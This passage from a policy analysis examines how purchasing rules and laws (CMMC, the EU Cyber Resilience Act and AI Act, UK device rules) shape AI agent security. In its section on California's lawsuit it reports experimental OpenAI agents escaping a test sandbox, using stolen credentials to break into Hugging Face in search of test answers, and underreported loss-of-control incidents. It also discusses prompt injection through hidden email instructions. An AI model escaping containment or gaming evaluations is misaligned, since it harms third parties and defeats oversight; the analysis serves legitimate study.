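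Estimates of the cost differ mainly in what they include. CSIS reports a Pentagon estimate of about $102,000 for a small company's first outside assessment at Level 2, of which about $31,000 goes to the assessor. The Pentagon left out the cost of the controls because contractors should have had them since 2017. The Small Business Administration (2026) put total costs at up to $593,800 for a small firm that needs an outside assessment and about $388,600, or about two thirds as much, for one that may assess itself.

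The small number of assessors was a more serious obstacle. GAO reported that 92 assessment firms were authorized by December 2025. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Raises Concerns Over CMMC Assessor Capacity Amid Phased Rollout* estimated that about 80,000 contractors needed Level 2 certification. If all these contractors needed an outside assessment every three years, each firm would have to complete about 290 a year. GAO warned that the Pentagon had not planned for a shortage of assessors, and that frequent waivers could defeat the program's purpose.

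DoD OIG's *Audit of the DoD's Process for Authorizing Third-Party Organizations* (2025) recommended a quality check on the assessors as well, to ensure that each firm met every requirement before the program authorized it to assess others.

### Lawsuits over false security claims

A contractor that lies about its security can be sued under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses from companies that defraud it. Employees who know about a fraud can file the suit themselves and keep a share of the money. The Justice Department began a campaign against false cybersecurity claims in October 2021.

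| Company | Settlement | Allegation |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco | $8.6 million, 2019 | Sold video surveillance software with known security flaws |
| Aerojet Rocketdyne | $9 million, 2022 | Misrepresented its compliance with cybersecurity rules |
| MORSECORP | $4.6 million, 2025 | Failed to meet contract security requirements and reported a false score |
| Raytheon and Nightwing | $8.4 million, 2025 | Used an internal system without the required controls |
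| Illumina | $9.8 million, 2025 | Sold gene-sequencing machines with software vulnerabilities |

Self-assessments can be very wrong. MORSECORP gave itself a score of 104 on a Pentagon scale that runs from -203 to 110. An outside consultant later scored the company at -142. It corrected its report almost a year after that, when it had already received a government subpoena.

The Cisco and Illumina cases are the most relevant to vendors of AI agents because they concerned the security of a product, while the others concerned contractors' own networks. A vendor that promised a ministry an agent with certain safeguards, and knowingly delivered one without them, might face a similar suit. But the Act punishes false claims, so a vendor that promises little is unlikely to be liable under it. A contract that calls for "best efforts" leaves much more room for argument about whether the vendor complied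 than one that requires a particular test score.

The settlements are also small relative to large companies' revenue. Raytheon's parent, RTX, has sales of about $80 billion a year, so it takes in $8.4 million in about an hour. For a smaller contractor like MORSECORP, the risk of a settlement of several million dollars is a much stronger reason to report its score honestly.

### Why the Pentagon suspended the audits

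The Pentagon began requiring CMMC self-assessments in contracts on 10 November 2025 and planned to start a second phase, with widespread outside assessments, a year later. It suspended that phase on 13 July 2026. In the Department of War's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* (2026), the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, cited "prohibitive compliance costs" for small businesses and too few assessors to meet the deadline. Michael Duffey, the under secretary for acquisition, said the rules were keeping out start-ups and small manufacturers that the military needed.

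The Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026) directed contracting officers to remove the suspended certification requirements from both current and new contracts. Contractors must still meet the NIST standard and submit self-assessments, and the Pentagon can inspect selected companies.

The Pentagon therefore kept requiring the controls but dropped most of the verification. This saves a compliant company the cost of an assessment, but a company that never installed the controls may save much more, because it can keep claiming to have them unless an inspector or an employee exposes it.

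Some of the cost came from large contractors' caution. CSIS notes that they increasingly demanded Level 2 from small subcontractors that did not handle controlled information, in case the contractors needed to share some with them later. The Pentagon could have limited that practice, or helped small firms with loans or grants, while keeping independent checks. The shortage of assessors would have been harder to solve by November.

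*US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Poireault, 2026) reported in August that self-assessment scores were at a record high, although contractors themselves doubted them. The MORSECORP case makes this finding plausible.

*Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (Harper, 2026) reports that by September the Pentagon had received more than 1,100 responses to its request for comments, and that over half supported the pause and some reform. Assessors, who had invested in a business that the pause threatened, asked how the Pentagon would now prove that contractors followed the rules. Davies told a conference that "compliance doesn't equal security", and that an assessment every few years shows a contractor's security at only one moment. She wanted continuous checks, and also protection for factory machinery, which CMMC did not address.

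In its request for comments, the Pentagon also asked which NIST controls meaningfully reduce risk, as Jenner & Block's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II* notes. The question is reasonable, but it came about nine years after the Pentagon began requiring the controls. In late October the reform task force outlined several short- and medium-term changes, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

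Meanwhile, the government proposed a similar standard for every agency's contractors. Faegre Drinker's *Second Quarter 2026 Government Contracts Policy and Regulatory Review* (2026) describes the June draft, which would require contractors that handle controlled information to meet a newer version of the NIST standard, report incidents within 72 hours and pass the main duties on to subcontractors.

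These rules affect agents that contractors use internally, which GSA's AI clause normally doesn't cover. The NIST standard requires a company to limit access for users and for "processes acting on behalf of authorized users", a phrase that describes AI agents well. If the consultant who connected an agent to her mailbox worked with controlled Pentagon information, her firm would have to restrict what that agent could open, but the agent's vendor would not have to change anything.

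Better controls on a contractor's network can also protect the contractor's other customers. But CSIS mentions that a company may instead build a separate environment for government information, which leaves the rest of its network unchanged.

### Microsoft's security logs

In June 2023 the US State Department discovered that hackers linked to China were reading its email. The hackers had stolen a Microsoft signing key and used it to forge access to mailboxes. A signing key is a secret code that Microsoft's servers use to recognize genuine logins. The hackers reached the accounts of more than 500 people at 22 organizations, including Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

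The State Department caught the intrusion through an alert it had set up for unusual entries in a log of opened messages. Microsoft included that log only in its more expensive license, which the department had paid for, so organizations with the standard license could not have found the intrusion in the same way.

Microsoft and the government disclosed the breach on 11 and 12 July. On 19 July, Microsoft announced that standard customers would get detailed records of email access and more than 30 other types of log data at no extra cost. It also extended the standard period for keeping logs from 90 to 180 days. Federal agencies had the new logs by February 2024, after a trial with a few of them, and other customers got them later. This is a clear case of spillover, since hospitals and small businesses received the same records as federal agencies.

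The government's position as a customer does not explain the timing. It was already one of Microsoft's largest customers in 2021, when, after the SolarWinds attack, members of Congress criticized the company for charging extra for logs. Microsoft responded that year mainly by promising the government $150 million in security services and, as ProPublica reported in 2024, giving agencies free upgrades to the expensive license for a limited time. Many agencies then began paying for the license because switching to another product would have been difficult. The agencies got better security, but Microsoft kept charging other customers extra for the logs.

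Official advice did not change Microsoft's practice of charging extra for security logs either. In April 2023 CISA and several allied agencies urged software makers to provide good logs at no extra charge. Microsoft changed its policy three months later, within about a week of the news that hackers had used a Microsoft key to read a cabinet secretary's email. Senators were criticizing the company, and it had to explain why customers needed to pay more to discover a failure of its own security.

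The breach and the publicity therefore probably explain most of Microsoft's decision, while CISA's earlier work gave the company a specific request to meet. Purchasing contributed less directly. The State Department's license made the discovery possible, and the loss of government email made the story national news. Microsoft may also have worried about losing customers, including government ones, but no agency had made free logs a condition of renewing its contract.

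The change also cost Microsoft less than designing a new safeguard would have, because it had already built the logging feature and only had to give up some revenue and pay for more storage. A vendor of AI agents is in a similar position if it already records what an agent reads and does but sells the full record only to its largest customers. Redesigning a model to resist hidden instructions is much harder, and a week of bad publicity would not bring about such a redesign.

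The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private experts that investigated major incidents, concluded in 2024 that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It recommended that all cloud companies include basic security logs in their standard service. This recommendation was also advisory and did not bind Microsoft's competitors.

### The Orange Book and its ratings

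In 1983 the Pentagon published its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book for the color of its cover. It defined security classes for operating systems and similar products, from A1, the highest, down to D, for products that failed to qualify for any other class.

| Class | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| C1 | Users can protect their own files from other users |
| C2 | Each person has a separate login, and the system records security-related actions |
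| B1 to B3 | The system enforces rules based on labels such as "secret", whatever the user wants; design and testing become stricter with each class |
| A1 | The vendor also uses formal mathematical methods to show that the design is secure |

Experts at the National Security Agency examined and rated each product, a far more demanding check than a signature. The evaluation was free for vendors, but preparing for it took a great deal of staff time. The government also tried to create a market for rated products. Its 1987 policy called for C2 protection within five years on multi-user federal systems that held sensitive information.

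Vendors did build products for C2. Microsoft designed Windows NT with that class in mind, and its individual logins, file permissions and security logs later reached home users when Microsoft based consumer versions of Windows on NT. Businesses also wanted these features, so government purchasing was not the only cause, but C2 is still one of the better examples of a purchasing standard that improved ordinary products.

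The ratings came too slowly. Windows NT 3.5 went on sale in September 1994 and received its C2 rating in the summer of 1995, when Microsoft was already selling version 3.51. The evaluation also covered only a computer without a network connection, just as offices were connecting theirs. An agency that wanted a current, networked computer therefore had to use a version or setup that the evaluators had not tested.

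The higher classes did worse. Lipner, who later defended attestation, led a project at Digital Equipment Corporation to build an A1 system for the company's VAX computers. Digital canceled it in 1990, although the system already worked and customers had begun to test it. It had too few likely buyers, lacked features they expected, and was subject to export controls that limited sales abroad. Lipner's *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (2015) recounts the history of the ratings.

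Agencies kept buying unrated products, which were often cheaper and newer, so a vendor that spent years earning a high rating could lose the sale to one that had spent the time on new features. As the private market for personal computers grew, government orders made up a smaller share of vendors' sales. By about 2000 the United States had replaced the Orange Book with the Common Criteria, an international scheme in which mostly private laboratories evaluate products.

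AI vendors release new models even faster than Microsoft released versions of Windows. By the time a year-long evaluation of an agent finished, the vendor would have already replaced the model. A short automated test for prompt injection after each update would fit this market better than a single long examination.

### What studies of purchasing have measured

Better evidence of spillover comes from buildings. In *Government green procurement spillovers* (2014), Timothy Simcoe and Michael Toffel studied California cities that required their own new public buildings to meet LEED, a private rating system for environmentally friendly construction. The rules did not apply to private developers. They compared these cities over time with similar ones that had no such rule.

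Private developers adopted LEED more often in the cities with a purchasing rule, and more local building professionals became qualified in it. The rules may not explain all of this, because cities with environmentally minded residents may be more likely both to pass a rule and to attract green buildings. Simcoe and Toffel reduced this problem by matching similar cities, used other statistical methods to test for cause, and concluded that the rules had caused part of the increase.

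Public projects probably gave architects and builders a reason to learn the standard, which made it easier for private developers to find people who knew it. Similarly, if agencies required permission limits and injection tests for AI agents, consultants and testing firms could learn to provide them, and private companies could hire the same people.

Spillover could be larger or smaller for software than for buildings. A vendor can send a new safeguard to millions of customers in one update, whereas a developer has to pay for each green building. But a vendor can also limit the safeguard to a government edition, as Microsoft did with Copilot. The study measured how many projects used the LEED standard, not how much energy the buildings saved. A count of vendors that adopt a security standard likewise would not show whether attacks on their products fail more often.

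In *Government Technology Policy, Social Value, and National Competitiveness* (2019), Frank Nagle of Harvard Business School examined a 2012 policy that French agencies should favor open-source software. By comparing the change in France with changes in other countries, he estimated that the policy led to nearly 600,000 additional contributions to open-source projects from France each year. Paying programmers to do the same work would have cost about $20 million a year. The benefits went well beyond the French government because anyone in the world could use the results. Nagle did not measure whether the software became more secure, but his estimate shows that a purchasing rule can change how much work programmers put into shared code.

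No comparable study of a cybersecurity purchasing rule appears to exist. One reason is that a national rule reaches most large vendors at the same time, leaving few similar companies for comparison. Another is that companies often do not discover or report breaches, so a fall in reported incidents might only mean that fewer people were looking. CMMC's gradual introduction might have let researchers compare contractors that faced an outside assessment early with similar ones that faced it later, but the suspension has removed that opportunity for now.

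AI agents would be easier to study in one respect, because researchers can measure how often an agent follows a fixed set of hidden instructions. They could test an agent's government and ordinary editions before and after a purchasing rule took effect, and compare the results with those for agents from vendors that do not sell to government. If only the government edition improved, the rule would have protected agencies but not other customers. If both editions improved more than the other vendors' agents, the rule would be a likely cause.

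## Laws that set security duties whoever the buyer is

A law can bind every vendor in a market, including those that sell nothing to government. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) is a broad law of this kind that covers hardware and software, including many AI agents. The EU's AI Act adds security duties for certain uses of AI and for the most capable models. A British law on connected consumer devices is much narrower but has been in force longer. In the United States, California has sued OpenAI under general state law, and the White House has obtained voluntary promises from six companies.

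| Measure | What the vendor must do | Who checks | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Design securely, supply patches, report attacks | Usually the vendor itself; national authorities can investigate | €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide sales, whichever is higher |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Make the system resist attacks | Usually the vendor itself; national authorities can investigate | €15 million or 3% of worldwide sales, whichever is higher |
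| AI Act, most capable models | Test the model and protect it from theft | European Commission | €15 million or 3% of worldwide sales, whichever is higher |
| British device law | Meet three basic requirements | Office for Product Safety and Standards | £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |
| California's suit | Whatever the court orders | The court | $2,500 per violation, plus restitution and profits |
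| White House Accord | Form a safety team and hire an auditor | The auditor and the company's board | None |

### Which agents the Cyber Resilience Act covers

The Act applies to hardware and software that can connect to a device or network and that a vendor supplies commercially in the EU. A desktop agent, a phone app and a browser with a built-in agent all qualify. The Act also covers the vendor's own remote servers if the product needs them to work. If the finance official had installed her email agent as a desktop app and the vendor ran the model itself, the Act would cover both the app and the model.

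An agent that people use only through a website generally falls outside the Act. Another EU law, the NIS2 directive, requires cloud companies to protect their own networks, which is closer to what FedRAMP checks. The same agent could therefore face different rules depending on whether people use it through an app or a website. The Act also doesn't cover agents that a company runs only for its own research, so it would not have applied to the OpenAI agent that entered Australia's Medicare portal.

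The Act covers free open-source software only if somebody supplies it as part of a business, for example by charging for it or using it to sell another service. Volunteers who contribute code to OpenClaw would have no duties. The project's planned foundation might count as an "open-source software steward", an organization that gives lasting support to free software meant for commercial use. A steward must have a security policy, cooperate with authorities and report some attacks, but authorities cannot fine it. A company that sold its own version of OpenClaw in the EU would have all the duties of a vendor.

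From December 2027, the Act would also require that company to report any flaw it finds in a component to whoever maintains the component, and to share the code for any fix it has written. OpenClaw's license does not require this. Sharing fixes under the Act could benefit everyone who uses the shared project, though the company could still keep private any new safeguard that does not repair a flaw in the original code.

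### Secure defaults and free patches

The main duties begin on 11 December 2027. A vendor must assess its product's security risks and design the product to deal with them. Where the assessment shows that they apply, the requirements include:

- no known exploitable vulnerabilities when the product goes on sale
- secure settings by default
- protection against unauthorized access
- as few openings for attackers as possible
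- a record of security-related activity, which the user can switch off
- security updates, installed automatically by default where this suits the product

Some of these requirements would change agents that people already use. In August 2026, OpenClaw still left its sandbox off by default and stored passwords unencrypted. A company that sold a copy with those settings in 2028 would have trouble justifying them. The required activity records resemble the detailed security logs that Microsoft stopped charging customers extra for in 2023.

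The vendor must fix vulnerabilities without delay and generally supply the patches free of charge. This duty lasts at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time. A public buyer would otherwise have to negotiate for these terms, and a hospital with less bargaining power gets them too.

Products on sale before December 2027 are exempt from the design duties unless the vendor substantially modifies them afterwards. A routine patch would not count, but a change that let an email summarizer send mail by itself probably would. Few agents are likely to stay exempt for long because vendors change them so often.

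These rules are hard to apply to prompt injection. Every current agent that reads outside material has a weakness that attackers know how to exploit, so a strict reading of the first requirement would keep all such agents off the market. But the Act's requirements depend on the vendor's risk assessment, and security must be appropriate to the risks, so a vendor could argue that narrow permissions and an approval step make the remaining risk acceptable. It is not yet clear how much remaining risk the authorities will accept.

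In most cases, the vendor checks its own product and declares that it complies. This resembles the attestation that the US government dropped in January 2026, but the EU vendor must also keep technical documents that support its declaration. National authorities can demand those documents, order corrections and have a product withdrawn or recalled. Vendors of browsers and general-purpose smart-home assistants can assess their own products only if they follow recognized standards. An agent in a browser may therefore get closer scrutiny than a similar agent in an email program.

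The fines are much larger than anything in the American purchasing rules. A company with worldwide sales of €10 billion could owe up to €250 million, while the US General Services Administration's clause caps the cost of removing a product at 25% of the order.

Governments can still set stricter security requirements for some of what they buy. Clifford Chance's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) explains that a member state should not add security requirements for selling a covered product on the EU market, but may add them when it buys or uses products for specific purposes such as defense, provided they are necessary and proportionate. A defense ministry could therefore require injection tests on top of the minimum that the Act sets for every customer.

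### Reports within 24 hours

One part of the Act has applied since 11 September 2026. It requires vendors to report severe security incidents and any vulnerability in their products that attackers are exploiting. It also covers products sold before that date. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet from the EU's cybersecurity agency, sets out the deadlines.

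| Report | Exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of becoming aware | Within 24 hours of becoming aware |
| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours of becoming aware | Within 72 hours of becoming aware |
| Final report | Within 14 days after a fix is available | Within a month after the 72-hour notification |

Suppose the vendor of the finance ministry's agent learns at nine on a Monday that someone is using instructions hidden in emails to steal files. If this counts as an exploited vulnerability, the early warning is due by nine on Tuesday and the fuller notification by nine on Thursday. Once the vendor adds a filter that stops the attack, it has 14 days to send the final report. The filter would probably count as a fix for this purpose, even though the underlying weakness remains.

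The vendor sends each report once, through a single online platform. It goes to the national cyber security response team responsible for that vendor, to its counterparts in other countries where the product is available, and to ENISA. The vendor must also inform affected users, so the ministry would have a right to hear about the attack without negotiating a contract clause.

It is uncertain whether vendors will report prompt injection this way. A vendor could argue that susceptibility to hidden instructions is a general limit of language models rather than a specific flaw in its agent. That reading would exempt the attacks most characteristic of agents. As with GSA's clause, a vendor that never looks for attacks also has little to report.

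Markovic (2026) reported in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* that the platform was running by mid-September. No count of reports from the first three months appears to be public, and nothing yet shows that a vendor fixed an agent faster because of the reporting duty. ENISA has until September 2028 to submit its first technical report on trends.

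### The AI Act's two sets of security duties

The AI Act regulates AI according to its use and, separately, the capability of the underlying model. A system is "high-risk" if it has a listed sensitive use, such as screening job applicants or deciding on public benefits, or if it is a safety component in certain regulated products. The vendor must make such a system resist outsiders who try to change its behavior or output. The attacks listed in the Act include poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model err, and many prompt injections fit the second description.

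The EU has postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The finance ministry's email summarizer would probably not be high-risk, but an agent that read letters from benefit claimants and recommended decisions would be. A hidden instruction in one of those letters could change someone's income.

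The duties for the most capable general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. The developer of such a model must test it against attack, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the computers that hold it. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers that breach these duties.

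Much of this protects the model itself, for example against theft of its weights. The required testing might lead developers to train models that better resist hidden instructions, but the Act sets no maximum success rate for attacks that use them. Vendors were already improving resistance before the Commission could fine anyone, and the gains in the Gray Swan tests cannot be traced to the Act.

### Britain's rules for connected devices

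Britain has more experience with a narrow security law. Since 29 April 2024, the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act has set three requirements for makers of internet-connected consumer products, such as cameras, televisions and smart speakers:

- Each device must have its own password or let the user choose one.
- The maker must publish a contact for people who find security flaws.
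- The maker must state how long it will supply security updates.

The password rule addresses a common kind of attack. In 2016, the Mirai malware took over hundreds of thousands of cameras, routers and other devices by trying about 60 standard username and password combinations. A maker can prevent that attack cheaply, and an inspector can check compliance by examining a few devices.

The third requirement is weaker because a maker can comply by promising updates for a very short time, as long as it publishes the end date. Shoppers then have to decide whether the period is long enough. The Cyber Resilience Act, by contrast, normally requires five years of updates.

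The best figures on the second requirement are from before the law took effect. Britain asked device makers to follow a voluntary code in 2018. Annual surveys for the IoT Security Foundation, an industry body, found that about 10% of makers worldwide had a public way to report flaws that year and about 27% did in 2022. Makers were improving without a legal duty, but after four years nearly three quarters still did not meet this request, which takes little more than a web page and someone to answer messages.

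A higher rate after April 2024 would not by itself show that the law worked, because the rate was already rising. The surveys also cover companies that may not sell in Britain. The government does not appear to have published comparable compliance rates for all three requirements before and after the law began. No large fine appears to be on record, but the regulator can also order a maker to comply, stop selling a product or recall it, and it may settle many cases without publicity.

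The law does little directly to secure AI agents. It covers a smart speaker with a built-in assistant, but not a program such as OpenClaw that people download onto an ordinary computer. Its requirements are still a useful model for a few agent settings. An inspector could check whether a sandbox is on by default as easily as whether two cameras share a password. Resistance to prompt injection is a matter of degree, so a rule requiring it would need a test with a passing score.

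### California's suit over the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of experimental models when agents running on them escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to California's complaint as summarized in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The agents reached five customer datasets. Hugging Face concluded that they had been looking for answers to the test.

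California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. OpenAI learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told the company.

The suit relies on two general laws. The first is the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta argues that OpenAI falsely told the public it tested its models under strict control. The second is public nuisance, a doctrine against activities that interfere with rights a whole community shares. Neither requires OpenAI to have sold anything to California, unlike a suit under the False Claims Act, which depends on a claim for government money.

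Public nuisance is the less predictable theory. California cities and counties used it against makers of lead paint, who settled for $305 million in 2019. In 2021 a California judge rejected a similar claim against opioid makers. OpenAI can argue that an intrusion into one company's servers did not injure the public at large. Bonta argues that the same testing practices endanger any computer connected to the internet, and in the complaint he cites other intrusions by OpenAI's agents.

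Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger. He also seeks restitution, the surrender of profits from the violations, and $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. The total penalty depends on what the court counts as a violation. OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by both defendants, the penalty would be $400,000. If it counted each misled user, the penalty could run into billions of dollars. The court order may matter more to OpenAI than a $400,000 penalty, because it could dictate how the company tests its agents.

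OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions. His point about other labs is relevant to whether OpenAI was unusually careless, but it doesn't answer the charge that OpenAI misled people about its own precautions.

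Four nonprofits, including Irreplaceable Education Fund and Public Citizen, had already filed a broader suit under the same competition law. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX as well as OpenAI. The nonprofits seek court orders, but they have less financial leverage than Bonta because only public prosecutors can seek civil penalties under that law.

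OpenAI had started to change its testing before either suit was filed. In its August report on the attack, the company said it was building more isolated test environments, restricting internet access and adding monitoring. The attack and the publicity probably prompted those changes. But Bonta's investigation has brought out more information. According to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents to investigators but had publicly disclosed only 27 of them.

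A win for California would mainly protect outsiders from OpenAI's agents while the company trains and tests them. It would not necessarily make an agent on an official's computer harder to hijack.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses his administration's name for AI. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The one-page text calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), but it contains no legal penalty.

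The Accord set no deadlines, but the companies agreed on some in early December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) gives them, and lists SpaceX in place of xAI. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team that monitors model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

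The companies can therefore meet the first deadline by signing a contract with an auditor. Whether the promise improves any product will depend on what the auditor examines. An audit could test whether agents can escape from a sandbox and how often they obey hidden instructions, or it could only check that the company has written policies on both. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Desai's firm sells AI assurance services, so it has an interest in accreditation rules, but the question is fair. The same doubt arose over FedRAMP's assessors, whom vendors also hire and pay.

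*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, 2025) scored 16 companies on what they had disclosed about commitments made from 2023 onward. The average score was just over half of the available points, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. For the commitment to protect model weights from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A low score means that outsiders could not tell whether a company had kept its commitment. It does not prove that the company did nothing, because companies have good reason to keep some security measures secret.

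The best argument for the Accord is its speed, since the companies signed it about ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start", and the text refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations", which leaves room for Congress to act. But Microsoft and Amazon have not signed, and companies that have can withdraw. By early December, the Accord's only visible result was a set of deadlines, none of which had passed.

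A voluntary promise may still have some legal force. If a company falsely told the public that an independent auditor was checking its models, a state could sue it for deception, much as California has sued OpenAI over its earlier assurances. This gives a careful company a reason to promise only what it is sure to do.

### Cost, delay and vague wording

Critics of laws like the Cyber Resilience Act usually object that they cost too much, especially for small vendors. When the European Commission proposed the Act in 2022, it estimated that compliance would cost about €29 billion and that fewer security incidents would save €180 billion to €290 billion a year. The savings are much harder to predict. Authorities cannot fine small firms for missing the 24-hour deadline, but these firms still have to design and document a secure product.

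Open-source groups feared that the first draft would make volunteers liable for software that companies used for free. Lawmakers responded by exempting noncommercial projects and creating the lighter duties for stewards. These changes removed most of the burden from people who earn nothing from the code, but they also leave free AI agents such as OpenClaw largely outside the Act unless a company sells them.

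Delay is a more serious weakness for AI agents. The Act's main duties will start more than five years after the Commission proposed them. The AI Act's high-risk duties will start sixteen months later than planned for the listed uses and a year later than planned for regulated products. Supporters of the long lead time can argue that vendors need it to redesign products and that a fixed date lets them start early. This argument is weaker when lawmakers postpone the date, because vendors that prepared on time then gain nothing over those that waited.

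Vendors also complain that they cannot tell what level of security counts as "appropriate". The wording is deliberately general so that the law still applies when technology changes. A statute written in 2022 with detailed rules for chatbots would barely cover agents that send email. European standards bodies are supposed to supply the detail, and a vendor that follows a recognized standard is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. For prompt injection, such a standard would need to specify the attacks, the number of attempts and the highest acceptable success rate. It would also need frequent revision as attackers adapt.

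## When a purchasing rule or a law changes a vendor's decision

A vendor facing a purchasing rule or a law must decide whether complying is worth the money. A simple model of that decision helps explain why some government demands have changed products and others have not.

### Two conditions

Suppose agencies will buy an agent only if it has a certain safeguard. Let *L* be the yearly profit the vendor would lose if agencies stopped buying, *p* the chance that they would discover the safeguard was missing, and *C* the yearly cost of the cheapest way to comply. A vendor that cares only about profit complies when

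*p* × *L* > *C*

If the vendor openly refuses, agencies know at once and *p* is 1. But a vendor can sign the contract and not deliver. If nobody checks its attestation, *p* is small, and even a large contract may not make it comply.

The vendor can give the safeguard to every customer or build a separate government edition. Either way it pays *B*, the cost of building the safeguard. If it gives the safeguard to everyone, it also loses *N*, the profit from ordinary customers who find it annoying, minus any extra profit from those who want it. If it builds a separate edition, it pays *E*, the cost of maintaining a second version. *C* is therefore *B* plus the smaller of *N* and *E*. When the vendor complies, other customers benefit only if

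*N* < *E*

This second condition does not depend on the cost of building the safeguard. Even an expensive safeguard can reach everyone if ordinary customers don't mind it, such as a filter that removes hidden instructions without users noticing. An approval step that keeps interrupting people is more likely to appear only in a government edition. Microsoft and OpenAI likewise restricted web search by default only for government users.

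If enough ordinary customers want a safeguard, *N* is negative, and the vendor may build it without any rule.

### An example with invented numbers

The table uses invented numbers, in millions of dollars a year. In this example, a country's agencies require an approval step before an agent can write to a new outside address.

| | Large AI company | Small AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Profit from all customers in the country | 1,000 | 5 |
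| Profit from government customers (*L*) | 20 | 4 |
| Building the safeguard (*B*) | 10 | 1 |
| Profit lost if ordinary customers get it too (*N*) | 200 | 0.3 |
| Maintaining a separate government edition (*E*) | 5 | 1.5 |
| Cheapest way to comply (*C*) | 15, with a separate edition | 1.3, with one product |
| Expected loss from not complying, if *p* is 80% | 16 | 3.2 |

The large company builds a government edition, because $16 million is slightly more than $15 million, and its other customers don't get the approval step. The small company changes its only product, so all its customers get the step.

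If agencies checked less carefully, the large company would stop complying once the chance of discovery fell below 75%, and the small company would stop once it fell below about a third.

A high fixed cost has the opposite effect. Suppose agencies also require a certification that costs $3 million, and can easily check who has it. The small company's total cost rises to $4.3 million, more than it earns from agencies, so it gives up those sales. The large company's total cost rises to $18 million, still less than the $20 million it earns from agencies.

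### How a law changes the calculation

If a law requires the same approval step for everyone, a separate government edition no longer helps. Let *M* be the vendor's yearly profit from all customers in the country, *F* the fine, and *q* the chance that the regulator catches a violation. If the regulator can also take the product off the market for a year, the vendor complies when

*q* × (*M* + *F*) > *B* + *N*

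Suppose *q* is 20%. The large company risks $1 billion in profit and a fine of $250 million, so its expected loss is $250 million. Giving everyone the safeguard costs $210 million, so it complies. The small company risks $5 million in profit and a fine of $1 million, so its expected loss is $1.2 million. Complying would cost $1.3 million, so it does not comply. In this example, the small company changes its product for its main customer but not for a regulator that seldom catches violators.

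The fine alone would not persuade the large company, because 20% of $250 million is only $50 million. The threat to withdraw the product matters more, but a regulator may hesitate to carry it out when millions of people depend on the product. FedRAMP faced a similar problem with Microsoft's GCC High.

A law can also make compliance cheaper because it requires every rival to add the approval step too. Under the purchasing rule, ordinary customers who dislike the step can switch to a rival without it. If the law cut the large company's lost profit from $200 million to $30 million, the safeguard would cost $40 million in total, and the fine alone would be enough to make the company adopt it.

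### Revenue from government and the cost of compliance

Vendors rarely publish their profit from government customers, but their revenue shows how much their dependence on government varies. *Palantir's US commercial revenue tops government for the first time* (Dina, 2026) reports that Palantir received $953 million from the US government in the third quarter of 2026, or 41% of its total revenue of $2.31 billion. Sales to American businesses were slightly higher, but the government's share did not fall over the year, because government revenue and total revenue both grew by 96%.

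Anthropic depends on government far less. In March 2026 it expected more than $500 million in annual recurring revenue from the public sector that year, according to court filings summarized in The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports that its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion. That is about $67 billion at a yearly rate, of which $500 million would be about 0.7%. The comparison is rough because the forecast is older and assumed that the Pentagon dispute would not drive customers away.

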